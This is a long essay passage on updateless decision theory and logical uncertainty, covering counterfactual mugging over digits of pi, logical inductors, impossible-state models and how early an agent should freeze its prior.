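A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised a "wishful thinking" objection to Dai's reading: if weights are tastes, one may as well care only about worlds where everything turns out well. He pointed out that science's preference for simple worlds leaves room for worlds that kill him. There are also infinitely many worlds where he wins easily, and others with bizarre rules, such as rewarding people for covering their skin in red paint. He used to favour simple worlds "because it works", meaning that decisions made this way mostly turned out well.

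The reply was that the reader also cares about worlds where things go badly, so a wishful prior is not their actual prior. The reply's explanation for wishful thinking was that evolution built brains that reward people for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning. On this account, a wishful thinker has miscalculated what their own prior implies.

The same dispute can arise over the tower of 2s. A wishful agent puts all its weight on an odd first digit. It will pay Omega and also accept a bet that wins $1 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Under the weights from Benford's law, that bet is worth $0.6089 − $39.11, or about −$38.50, so an agent with those weights has no reason to adopt the wishful ones. But the wishful agent values the bet at +$1, so it has no reason to give up its weights either. The reply explains why people don't switch to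 a wishful prior, but it doesn't show that someone who already has one is mistaken.

The reader's old answer, "because it works", is more convincing for mathematics than for physics. If all possible worlds are real, a gambler who relies on luck wins in some of them. Another commenter noted that someone who ignores every world where a coin lands heads will be "wrong in about half the worlds" and won't mind. But the powers of 2 have the same first digits in every possible world. Suppose someone buys a thousand coupons at 50 cents each, one for each of a thousand large powers of 2, and a coupon pays $1 if its number begins with an even digit. About 391 will pay, so the buyer loses about $109 in every possible world. This makes it hard to regard the buyer as someone with unusual tastes. It also counts against caring about the odd-digit world in Omega's puzzle, because nobody in any possible world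 collects the $9.

The best reply in defense of the caring reading is that only the most basic weights are tastes. On LessWrong, a defender of this reading gave the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone who has not been told this gives heads 50%, because they care about worlds where things behave simply and they have seen many ordinary coins. The 50% follows from a more basic weight and some reasoning, and the reasoning can be wrong. Similarly, the person who buys coupons at 50 cents may have the same basic weights as everyone else but have made a mistake in working out what they imply.

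This answers the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't make 39.11% a degree of caring. An agent that works out all the implications of its basic weights gives an even first digit 100%, and it gets 39.11% only by stopping early. How far it has calculated is a fact about what it knows. The defender seems to have accepted something like this. When asked whether they cared equally about worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 and worlds where it is 7, they answered that mathematical doubt still gets ordinary probabilities, and that only doubt about one's location becomes a matter of values. They would treat mathematical doubt as a matter of values too if they came to believe that inconsistent universes exist.

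Someone who still wants to care about the odd-digit world can treat 60.89% as the belief in an odd digit that the agent would have had before calculating, and say that the agent's values lead it to keep acting on that belief afterwards. This position is consistent, and it resembles what Slepnev's AI does when it fixes its own uncertainty in a successor. But the agent's values then determine only whether the odd-digit world counts, while the study of first digits determines how much. If somebody found a better estimate, the agent would have to care about that world more or less than before, and people's concern for others does not usually depend on such estimates.

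### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent's choices alone don't determine its weights. Suppose an agent knows that the first digit is even and still pays Omega $10 whenever the prize for an odd digit is above $6.42. These choices fit the Benford weights of 0.6089 for odd and 0.3911 for even, since 6.42 × 0.6089 is about the same as 10 × 0.3911. But they also fit an agent that weights the two parities equally and counts each dollar as worth 1.56 times as much in the odd-digit world. Baccelli describes this ambiguity between probability and utility, and it is no easier to resolve for mathematical claims.

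The usual way of inferring probabilities from choices also rules out doubt about mathematics. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for a claim by the odds at which the person would bet on it. They showed that the bets are coherent, meaning no combination of them guarantees a loss, only if the probabilities obey the laws of probability. Anyone who sells a bet on a theorem for less than its full value is bound to lose money, so a coherent bettor must be certain of every theorem.

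Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory of choice under uncertainty on similar ideas, saw the difficulty. Under his theory, someone asked to bet on a remote digit of pi must bet as if they had already calculated it, however long that would take. In 1967, he asked whether one could improve the theory in this respect or whether that would "entail paradox". He was inclined to think it would but could not prove it.

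Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, quotes the passage and proposes an improvement. He imagines offering someone either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. In the story the box holds $200, but the person knows only the rule, not the digit. If every state of the world must be consistent, the box holds $200 in all of them, and the theory can't distinguish it from $200 in cash. A person who takes the $100 then seems to prefer less money. Lipman instead treats that choice as evidence that the person allows for an impossible state, in which the digit is 1 and the box is empty.

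He does not start by listing all the impossible states one might need. The list would need at least 100,000 states to cover bets on each of the first 10,000 digits, and the theory would require preferences over every way of attaching payoffs to them. It would also require someone to have sensible preferences after learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

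Lipman starts from options defined only on possible states and the person's rankings of them after receiving different pieces of consistent information. The person reacts differently to some logically equivalent pieces of information. For example, they take the box when told that it holds $200, but take the cash when told only the rule about √2. Lipman then adds impossible states where one of the equivalent pieces is true and the other is not.

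His theorem gives conditions under which such a person maximises expected utility over the enlarged set of states. A utility function must be able to represent the person's ranking after each set of information. The person's judgments of which information tells them more must also be consistent. If A tells them at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A must tell them at least as much as C. And A must tell them at least as much as a collection of facts exactly when it tells them at least as much as each fact in the collection. These conditions are necessary, and sufficient if one of two further conditions holds. The necessary conditions exclude some realistic people, such as someone with time for only one step of reasoning, who might get from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C.

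In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman describes this approach as giving an agent's logic "the same basis as a utility function or subjective probability". Deriving the impossible states from the agent's preferences does not establish the caring reading, because the states are a way of representing the agent's choices, and different sets of states can represent the same choices. If utility equals the dollar amount, someone who takes the $100 might give a weight above 1/2 to a state where the box is empty, or a weight above 2/3 to a state where it somehow holds $50. The choice does not show which of these is the case, or whether either weight measures belief or care.

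The model also gives little support for paying Omega after doing the calculation. One of Lipman's two further conditions requires that once a person has recognised which possible state they are in, only the payoffs in that state affect their choice. A person who meets this condition, prefers more money and has worked out the first digit of 2^65,536 will refuse to pay. Under that condition, the impossible states represent the person's ignorance, so they stop affecting the choice once the person knows the answer.

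Cozic (2005), for example, uses impossible states for a similar purpose in *Impossible states at work*, to model the choices of people who don't see all the consequences of their beliefs. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* instead favours the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a rival to Savage's, partly because it does not force an agent to consider things she takes to be impossible. In that framework, an agent who had proved the digit even would not need preferences about its being odd.

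### Prices that no trader can exploit

Yuan points out that coherent probabilities allow doubt only about which structure satisfying the axioms of arithmetic is the real one, and a digit of pi is the same in all of these structures, so coherence allows no doubt about it. If coherence is therefore too strict a standard for mathematical claims, a weaker one might still separate good weights from bad ones. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, proposes one that a reasoner can meet without knowing every theorem.

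We can picture the standard as a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for coupons that pay $1 if a given mathematical claim is true, and traders may buy or sell at that price. Over time, a separate process proves theorems that settle more of the coupons. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

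Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is even" at 60 cents for ever more remote digits of pi. If half the digits are even, a trader who bets against each claim makes an average of 10 cents a coupon, and the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 60 cents. As Yuan notes, it eventually gives each possible value of a very remote digit a probability of about 1/10, even though nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed.

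A commenter on Yuan's post explained how to build such a reasoner. It simulates all the efficient traders, combines them into one firm, and looks for prices at which the firm would not trade. The traders' orders must change continuously as prices change, so a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices exist. If the firm never trades, it cannot make money from the reasoner, and neither can any of the traders in it.

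This standard constrains beliefs because proofs determine what the coupons pay. A trader who thinks a digit is even can be right or wrong, and collects a real dollar if right. A preference for vanilla over chocolate is never settled this way. Suppose someone knowingly keeps paying 60 cents a coupon because she cares more about money in worlds where remote digits are even. The traders take her money, but she can say she is satisfied because she counts gains in worlds that mathematics rules out. Her losses can show that 60 cents is a poor estimate, but that doesn't refute her, because she never offered it as an estimate. She can treat her weight as a taste if she accepts unlimited losses in the real world.

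Once a logical inductor has a proof that a digit is even, its price for that claim goes to $1 and stays there, so an agent that gives weight to the odd-digit world has to take that weight from an earlier day's prices. If the agent still sold coupons on an even digit at the old price of 39 cents, anyone who had seen the proof could buy them and collect $1 each. The agent can avoid these losses if, as with UDT1.5, it calculates the digit before any straight bet and uses the old weight only in Omega's muggings. But then the market no longer tests the old weight, because the agent never trades at it.

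The standard also leaves some freedom before the proof, because it forbids only unlimited losses. A reasoner can misjudge any finite number of claims and still meet it. Two logical inductors can both meet the standard and give the same digit different probabilities on the same day. If Omega plays only once, with that digit, one of them might pay while the other refuses. This resembles the arbitrariness that led Dai to the caring reading, and a designer may have to choose between the two reasoners on other grounds. But their probabilities are still estimates, and a proof will show which was closer.

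### Defining probability by bets

David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) continues the debate about whether bets are all there is to probability. Matolcsi likes the view that probabilities exist only in people's heads, but he does not want to treat someone's 50% credence that Bigfoot is in the next room like a taste for vanilla ice cream. One could say the same of a 90% credence that the first digit of the tower of 2s is even. He does not think a prior that favours worlds produced by short programs solves the problem, because someone can invent a programming language with Bigfoot built in.

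He next tries defining a probability as the odds at which one would bet either way. He argues that even expecting something is a bet, since it means spending time planning for one outcome and not another. But it is hard to choose the stakes. Suppose someone is offered $1 if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years, or $10 if there is. Ten dollars will buy very little during hyperinflation, so the choice depends on the value of the money as well as on how likely hyperinflation is.

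Matolcsi therefore replaces money with chocolate, and tests this on Sleeping Beauty, who again wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Each time she wakes, she can choose to get chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to get it with probability p. Her probability for heads is the p at which she is indifferent. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is worth twice as much as eating it once, p is 1/3. If a second, forgotten chocolate adds nothing, she wants only to eat chocolate at least once. Betting on heads achieves that with probability 1/2, and the alternative achieves it with probability

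½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = (3p − p²)/2.

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives p of about 0.382. Her "probability" for heads therefore depends on a view about the value of repeated experiences.

Matolcsi's cleanest version uses a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. Even this version fails for some questions, such as how probable it is that we live in a simulation, because we have to say whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

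The planet comparison works well at first for the tower of 2s. Someone who has not calculated the digit should be indifferent between a planet that appears if the digit is even and one that appears with probability 39.11%. After the calculation, they should choose the planet that depends on an even digit. An agent that still pays Omega should do the same, because it calculates before making straight bets. By Matolcsi's definition, that agent's probability for an even digit is 100%, although its dealings with Omega fit a weight of 39.11%. The definition therefore suggests that a weight kept after a proof is not a probability, which agrees with the caring reading. But it does not follow that the weight is a degree of caring, since an agent could keep it just to honour an earlier commitment.

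One reader of the essay objected that how likely something is and what wins hypothetical bets are different ideas, even when they give the same numbers. In this reader's view, the essay shows that some theories of probability are flawed but doesn't undermine probability itself. Mathematics gives the objection some support. After the friend's remark, the person with the formula for a cone's surface becomes more confident in the formula itself, whether or not anybody offers a bet.

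Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions such as whether it will rain. For stranger questions, he prefers to ask which action leads to a better world by his own values, and he planned to develop in later posts a way of weighing an action's effects across infinitely many possible worlds. In the comments, he describes a version of the short-program prior in which a simply described random process generates what he observes. None of this would help an agent that wants to give weight to the odd-digit world, because no program that calculates 2^65,536 correctly gets an odd first digit. The agent would have to add that world itself and choose its weight. It could not get the weight from straight bets, because by then those bets would imply a zero chance of an odd digit.

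## How much known mathematics an agent should set aside, and from when

An agent that pays Omega over a digit it has already calculated is acting on weights from before the calculation. It must have frozen those weights at some date, after which it stopped changing them in response to what it proved. The choice of date matters because the agent knew less mathematics at earlier dates. Dai worried about this in the bargain between the paperclip and staples maximisers, where an agent might have to honour even the deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

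A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced "the 10,000th decimal digit of pi" in Omega's speech with "the 10,000th positive integer", then with "the smallest non-negative integer", and then with "0". All of these are even, so Omega asks for $100 in every case. Anyone who would pay in the pi case but not in the 0 case has to say at which step paying becomes a mistake. The commenter pointed out that the puzzle already lets the agent work out the digit of pi, so the difficulty of calculating it doesn't justify treating that case differently. Nesov replied that facts about 0 are harder to alter in an agent's mind. This may explain why the later cases seem worse, but it doesn't establish at which step the agent should stop paying.

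### Possible stopping points

One suggestion in the discussion of Dai's bargain was to look at the first moment when anybody could have chosen the agent's policy. For an AI, this is when its programmers write it, so the AI may treat as uncertain whatever they were unsure of. If they knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, it should pay only when the bargain depends on the millionth. This rules out paying over 1 + 1 = 2, which the programmers knew, and it fits Slepnev's argument about writing a successor, where paying is worthwhile because the author doesn't know the answer.

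But it also makes the decision depend on accidents. If two programmers built AIs for the same purpose and one of them happened to have looked up the digit, only the other's AI would pay Omega. We could avoid this by asking what the programmers were unable to compute, instead of what they had not computed. But the AI would then refuse to pay when the bet is on the millionth digit of pi, because an ordinary computer can find that digit in seconds. Neither version applies to a person who meets Omega, because a person has no programmer.

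An agent could set aside the mathematics it was unable to compute when it was first able to commit to anything. This works for people as well as AIs, but an agent may be able to commit while it knows very little. A program that could rewrite its own code before it had proved anything could again treat 1 + 1 = 2 as a coin flip. The agent could wait until it knows more, but Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that it never reaches a point where it knows enough to freeze its prior for good. There is always more to learn, and the agent can't easily judge beforehand what will help.

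Another candidate criterion, from the discussion of proof lengths, is that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. This excludes 1 + 1 = 2 for a reason connected with the puzzle, since Omega needs a usable answer to what the agent would have done. But the threshold depends on how the agent's program is written. Padding the program with useless code would make facts about the agent harder to prove, so the agent could avoid having to pay when the coin is one of some digits. The criterion also covers only which questions Omega can sensibly ask, so a fact could meet it and still give the agent no reason to pay.

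### What a poor date costs

To see what is at stake in the choice of date, suppose Omega plays the mugging many times, using a different mathematical claim each time. In one series the claims are about remote digits of pi. Omega asks for $100 when the digit is even and gives a payer $10,000 when it is odd. In another series, Omega works through a long list of numbers near 10¹⁰⁰. It asks for $100 when the number has smaller factors, and gives a payer $10,000 when the number is prime. About 1 in 230 such numbers is prime, so an agent that always pays gets an average of

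1/230 × 10,000 − 229/230 × 100 ≈ −$56

per game. The table shows the average result for agents that freeze their weights at different stages, assuming that half of the remote digits are even.

| What the agent knows when it freezes its weights | Digits of pi | Numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, so it treats each claim as a separate fair coin | Pays, +$4,950 | Pays, −$56 |
| How often such claims are true, but no particular answers | Pays, +$4,950 | Refuses, $0 |
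| Every answer | Refuses, $0 | Refuses, $0 |

Freezing too late costs the agent $4,950 a game on the digits of pi, and freezing too early costs it $56 a game on the primes. An agent that froze before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2 would pay $100 every game and never collect a prize if Omega used that fact.

The middle row is the best in both series, but it may not correspond to any date. An agent that calculates a million digits of pi to count the even ones also learns the millionth digit. It may have done this long before it learned anything about primes, and then there would be no time at which it knew the frequencies but not the answers in both series.

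The top row looks bad partly because that agent treats each number as a separate coin toss. If an agent's early weights link claims to one another, it will stop paying once it learns how rare primes are, just as drawing a red ball changes the best answer in Dai's urn example. An agent could therefore learn a great deal without ever revising its early weights, but it would need suitable weights at a time when it knew very little.

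### Declining to calculate

An agent might try to avoid the problem by not calculating the digit. Soto gives the example of an agent that may one day face a mugging over the trillionth digit of pi. The agent has a reason not to learn the digit, because if it lets its actions depend on the answer, it will lose the benefit of coordinating with its counterpart in the other case. It also has many ordinary reasons to learn the digit.

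For an agent that always acts on its latest beliefs, calculating the digit before a straight bet at the same stakes as the mugging raises the bet's value from $4,950 to $5,000. Staying ignorant therefore costs the agent $50 on each straight bet but gains it $4,950 on each mugging. Ignorance is the better policy unless the agent expects more than 99 straight bets for every mugging.

An agent that could foresee its problems would not have to choose how much mathematics to set aside. Soto imagines that only a quiz-show host will ever ask about the digit. The agent could then calculate the digit when asked, answer, and forget it. If it knew instead that this exact mugging was the only danger, it could learn the digit and commit to paying in that one case. But agents usually don't know what situations they will meet, or what a piece of mathematics will be useful for.

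Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because for such an agent learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated for illustration when he described updateless agents as scared of information. But the past self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which information, and agents with different priors will decide differently. The agent also can't put off this decision until it has learned everything, because the decision would then depend on what it had learned. Yudkowsky's reply shows that the agent can safely calculate the digit, but how well the agent uses the result still depends entirely on the quality of its early weights.

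### Early weights that leave room for learning

Abram Demski tried to construct such weights in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. An agent whose beliefs improve as it proves more theorems will disagree with its earlier self about whether to pay Omega. Demski therefore preferred to judge policies by a fixed prior that leaves mathematical facts uncertain, but he noted that this prior needs more structure than assigning every statement a probability of 1/2.

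His prior comes from building theories at random, by drawing sentences one at a time and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The consistency test uses only elementary logic and some general laws about what arithmetic can prove, and it treats "the digit is even" as an unanalysed unit. Some theories therefore include the claim that the digit is odd. But the laws include the principle that whatever arithmetic proves is true, so every theory that contains "arithmetic proves that the digit is even" must also contain "the digit is even".

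When the agent finds a proof, it updates on the proof's existence, not directly on the claim. Demski chose this because the agent's early self has no reason to trust whatever its later self asserts, but the frozen prior already specifies what to believe if a proof exists. The agent treats a proof from another computer running the same logic exactly like one of its own. If a situation has almost no connection with impossible worlds, an agent using the frozen prior should choose nearly the same policy as one that had updated on the mathematics. In the mugging, an agent using the frozen prior can still choose to pay.

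So Demski keeps the distribution over theories fixed and lets proofs change what the agent does within it. The construction was incomplete. Demski had not shown that the agent's beliefs become consistent as it proves more theorems, and the agent doesn't come to doubt a claim after a long, unsuccessful search for a proof, though it surely should.

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes the conflict between the earlier and later selves as a difference in goals, because only the earlier self, which doesn't know the mathematical fact, has to "care about" worlds where that fact is false. As with Slepnev's successor, this is right only if the weight the earlier self gave those worlds was a goal and not an estimate.

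In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why ordinary coins cause much less trouble than mathematical facts do. In the usual models of updateless choice, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation, so it can choose a complete policy at once and its later selves can follow it without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics will have later selves cleverer than itself. It can't list what to do after every possible proof, so it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't understand.

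Garrabrant calls this robust delegation, the problem of how a limited agent, usually a human, can direct a more powerful one, usually an AI. He argues that an agent can avoid conflict with its future selves only if one centre of control governs all of them. That centre must be simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the later selves must use all their extra ability on its behalf. On this view, the agent should keep something simple fixed and let everything else improve. Garrabrant doesn't say how to build such an agent, and if the early self gets the simple part wrong, a much more capable agent will act on the mistake.

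*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a more concrete arrangement using a logical inductor, a reasoner that sets prices on mathematical claims. An early stage of the inductor chooses the policy, and later stages carry it out. The early stage's ignorance is useful because its prices can still reflect the correlations that make cooperation worthwhile. But someone has to decide how early that stage should be, and the table above shows the losses a poor choice can cause.

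More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved in *Understanding Trust* that an agent choosing its whole policy at once from a frozen prior never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its results. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two are equally good under this assumption.

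This supports the claim that freezing protects an agent from conflict with itself. But Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the result, because it covers an agent that makes every choice in one calculation. Such an agent has no new mathematics to learn and never has to trust a later self that knows more, whereas real agents must do new thinking when they face a new situation. Demski and colleagues also prove a version for agents that choose one action at a time, but it requires the agent to believe that its separate choices are already well coordinated, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

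### Revising the weights themselves

Some writers would let the agent change its early weights if it discovers that they were badly chosen. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that commit to a plan before they have thought of every relevant possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores any possibility it thinks of later and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under that revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

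Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but it can predict her and will swerve if it expects her to answer daring with daring. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while the opponent dares, and nothing if the opponent swerves. She plans to dare whatever happens and expects her opponent to swerve, but the opponent dares. Alice now considers for the first time that some opponents might be crazy and dare no matter what.

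Suppose Alice should have given a crazy opponent a probability of p. Her plan of always daring was then worth −10p, while swerving in reply to daring was worth −1, so the open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10. This saves her from crashing into a crazy opponent, but a normal opponent that foresees her reasoning can exploit it by daring to make her think of crazy opponents. She then loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation.

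They leave mathematical uncertainty to future work, but their approach suggests a way to reach the middle row of the table. An agent that had given a weight of 1/2 to each number near 10¹⁰⁰ being prime could learn how rare primes are and conclude that it should have started with 1/230. It would then stop paying, without having used its knowledge of whether any particular number is prime.

Once the agent has done the calculation, however, another natural answer to "what weight should I have started with?" is 100% for the truth. To keep paying in problems that depend on a digit of pi, the agent needs a principle that lets its prior reflect the frequency of primes but not the parity of a particular digit. In a comment under Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one of the three developers of open-minded updatelessness wrote that they had two grounds for revision in mind, becoming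 aware of new possibilities and reflecting on how to set priors. Calculating a digit seems to be neither. But people also learned how rare primes are by proving theorems, so the agent would have to explain why learning that counts as reflecting on how to set priors and calculating a digit does not.

### A date that moves

Demski's own post begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever because of that toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent finds each week's offer as good as the first and keeps paying, so after a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by this point, and suggests that those who don't should imagine the same game with a digit of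 pi in place of the coin.

In this game, one could defend the agent by saying that its prior was reasonable, but another of Demski's examples involves an unreasonable prior. The agent's prior gives some weight to being in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to act on their latest information in every other world. An agent that finds itself on Earth may then refuse to pay Omega because of the lizards' reward. With Nesov's sums, a weight of one in a thousand on Lizard World is enough if the lizards offer $10 million, because this adds $10,000 to the expected value of refusing. An agent needs a broad prior to be able to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior will also give weight to many worlds like Lizard World. If the agent never updates, it may keep acting for the rewards in those worlds forever.

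Someone who takes the weights to be tastes can't easily call this a mistake. On Dai's reading, an agent that gives the lizards weight cares about what happens in their world, and it gets what it wants by pleasing them. Demski's complaint assumes that a prior can be wrong in a way the agent would want to correct. He says we are trying to find out which prior is "correct", and compares this to the view that moral questions have right answers. This assumption makes his open-minded agent more sensible than one stuck with its first weights, but it means giving up the tolerance of arbitrary weights that attracted Dai to the caring reading.

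Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at an earlier freezing date, and that date advances without limit. Suppose that in week t the agent uses what it knew in week t/2, and that it works out Omega's digit in week 10. It pays every week through week 19 and refuses from week 20 onwards. If the digit is even, it loses $1,900 in total. With equal weights on even and odd, the 19 payments were worth 19 × $4,950 = $94,050.

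This agent waits a while before updating on each mathematical fact, but eventually updates on all of them. It can benefit from coordinating with its counterpart in the short run without paying Omega forever. The drawback is that its earlier and later selves conflict, since in week 1 it would have preferred to go on paying. Demski does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. Eventual Learning also doesn't specify how long the delay should be, so we must still choose how far behind the agent should stay, instead of when to freeze.

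He also sketches a different compromise, modelled on bargaining between the two possibilities. Suppose Omega will ask five times and the agent has $500. The agent maximises the product of what it ends up with in the two cases, instead of adding up the values.

| Times the agent pays | Money if it wins | Money if it loses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
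| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice. People often help others in a similar way, giving some of what they have but not all of it. Demski concedes that the losing side has no reason to enter this bargain, since the winning side offers it nothing in return. He has to imagine that the two have also agreed on other exchanges, which he does not describe.

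### Updating on mathematics but not on coins

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed a simpler rule, that an agent should update on everything it calculates and nothing it observes. The agent would pay Omega when the offer depends on a physical coin but refuse when it depends on a digit of pi, as Dai's 2009 agent does when it recalculates. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* similarly held that an agent should keep to its prior about physics and learn about logic.

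The rule needs no freezing date for mathematics, and 1 + 1 = 2 causes no difficulty because the agent never sets it aside. The rule costs the agent $4,950 for each mugging over a digit it has calculated without first committing to pay. The first commenter accepted this cost because they expected such muggings to be rare. An agent that expected a mugging could still commit to paying, for example by building another agent that would pay.

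Soto had two main objections. He doubted that there is a sharp line between what an agent calculates and what it observes, though he allowed that this might not matter in practice. He was more worried about commitment races. In Chicken, a player who commits to driving on can force the other to swerve, so each wants to commit before learning that the other has done so. Thinking about the other player can reveal what it will do, so there is pressure to commit before thinking much. An agent that updates on all its calculations may keep giving way to agents that commit early. The commenter replied that refusing to update on mathematics seemed to be what leads to such terrible decisions, and asked for a realistic bargain in which refusing helps. Soto answered in general terms that some priors will favour early commitment, but he did not give a worked example.

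Dai had listed the same difficulty in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He wrote that commitment races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, and that it is unclear how to make the most obvious idea of updatelessness about logic work. He was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to the question of how to make progress in philosophy.
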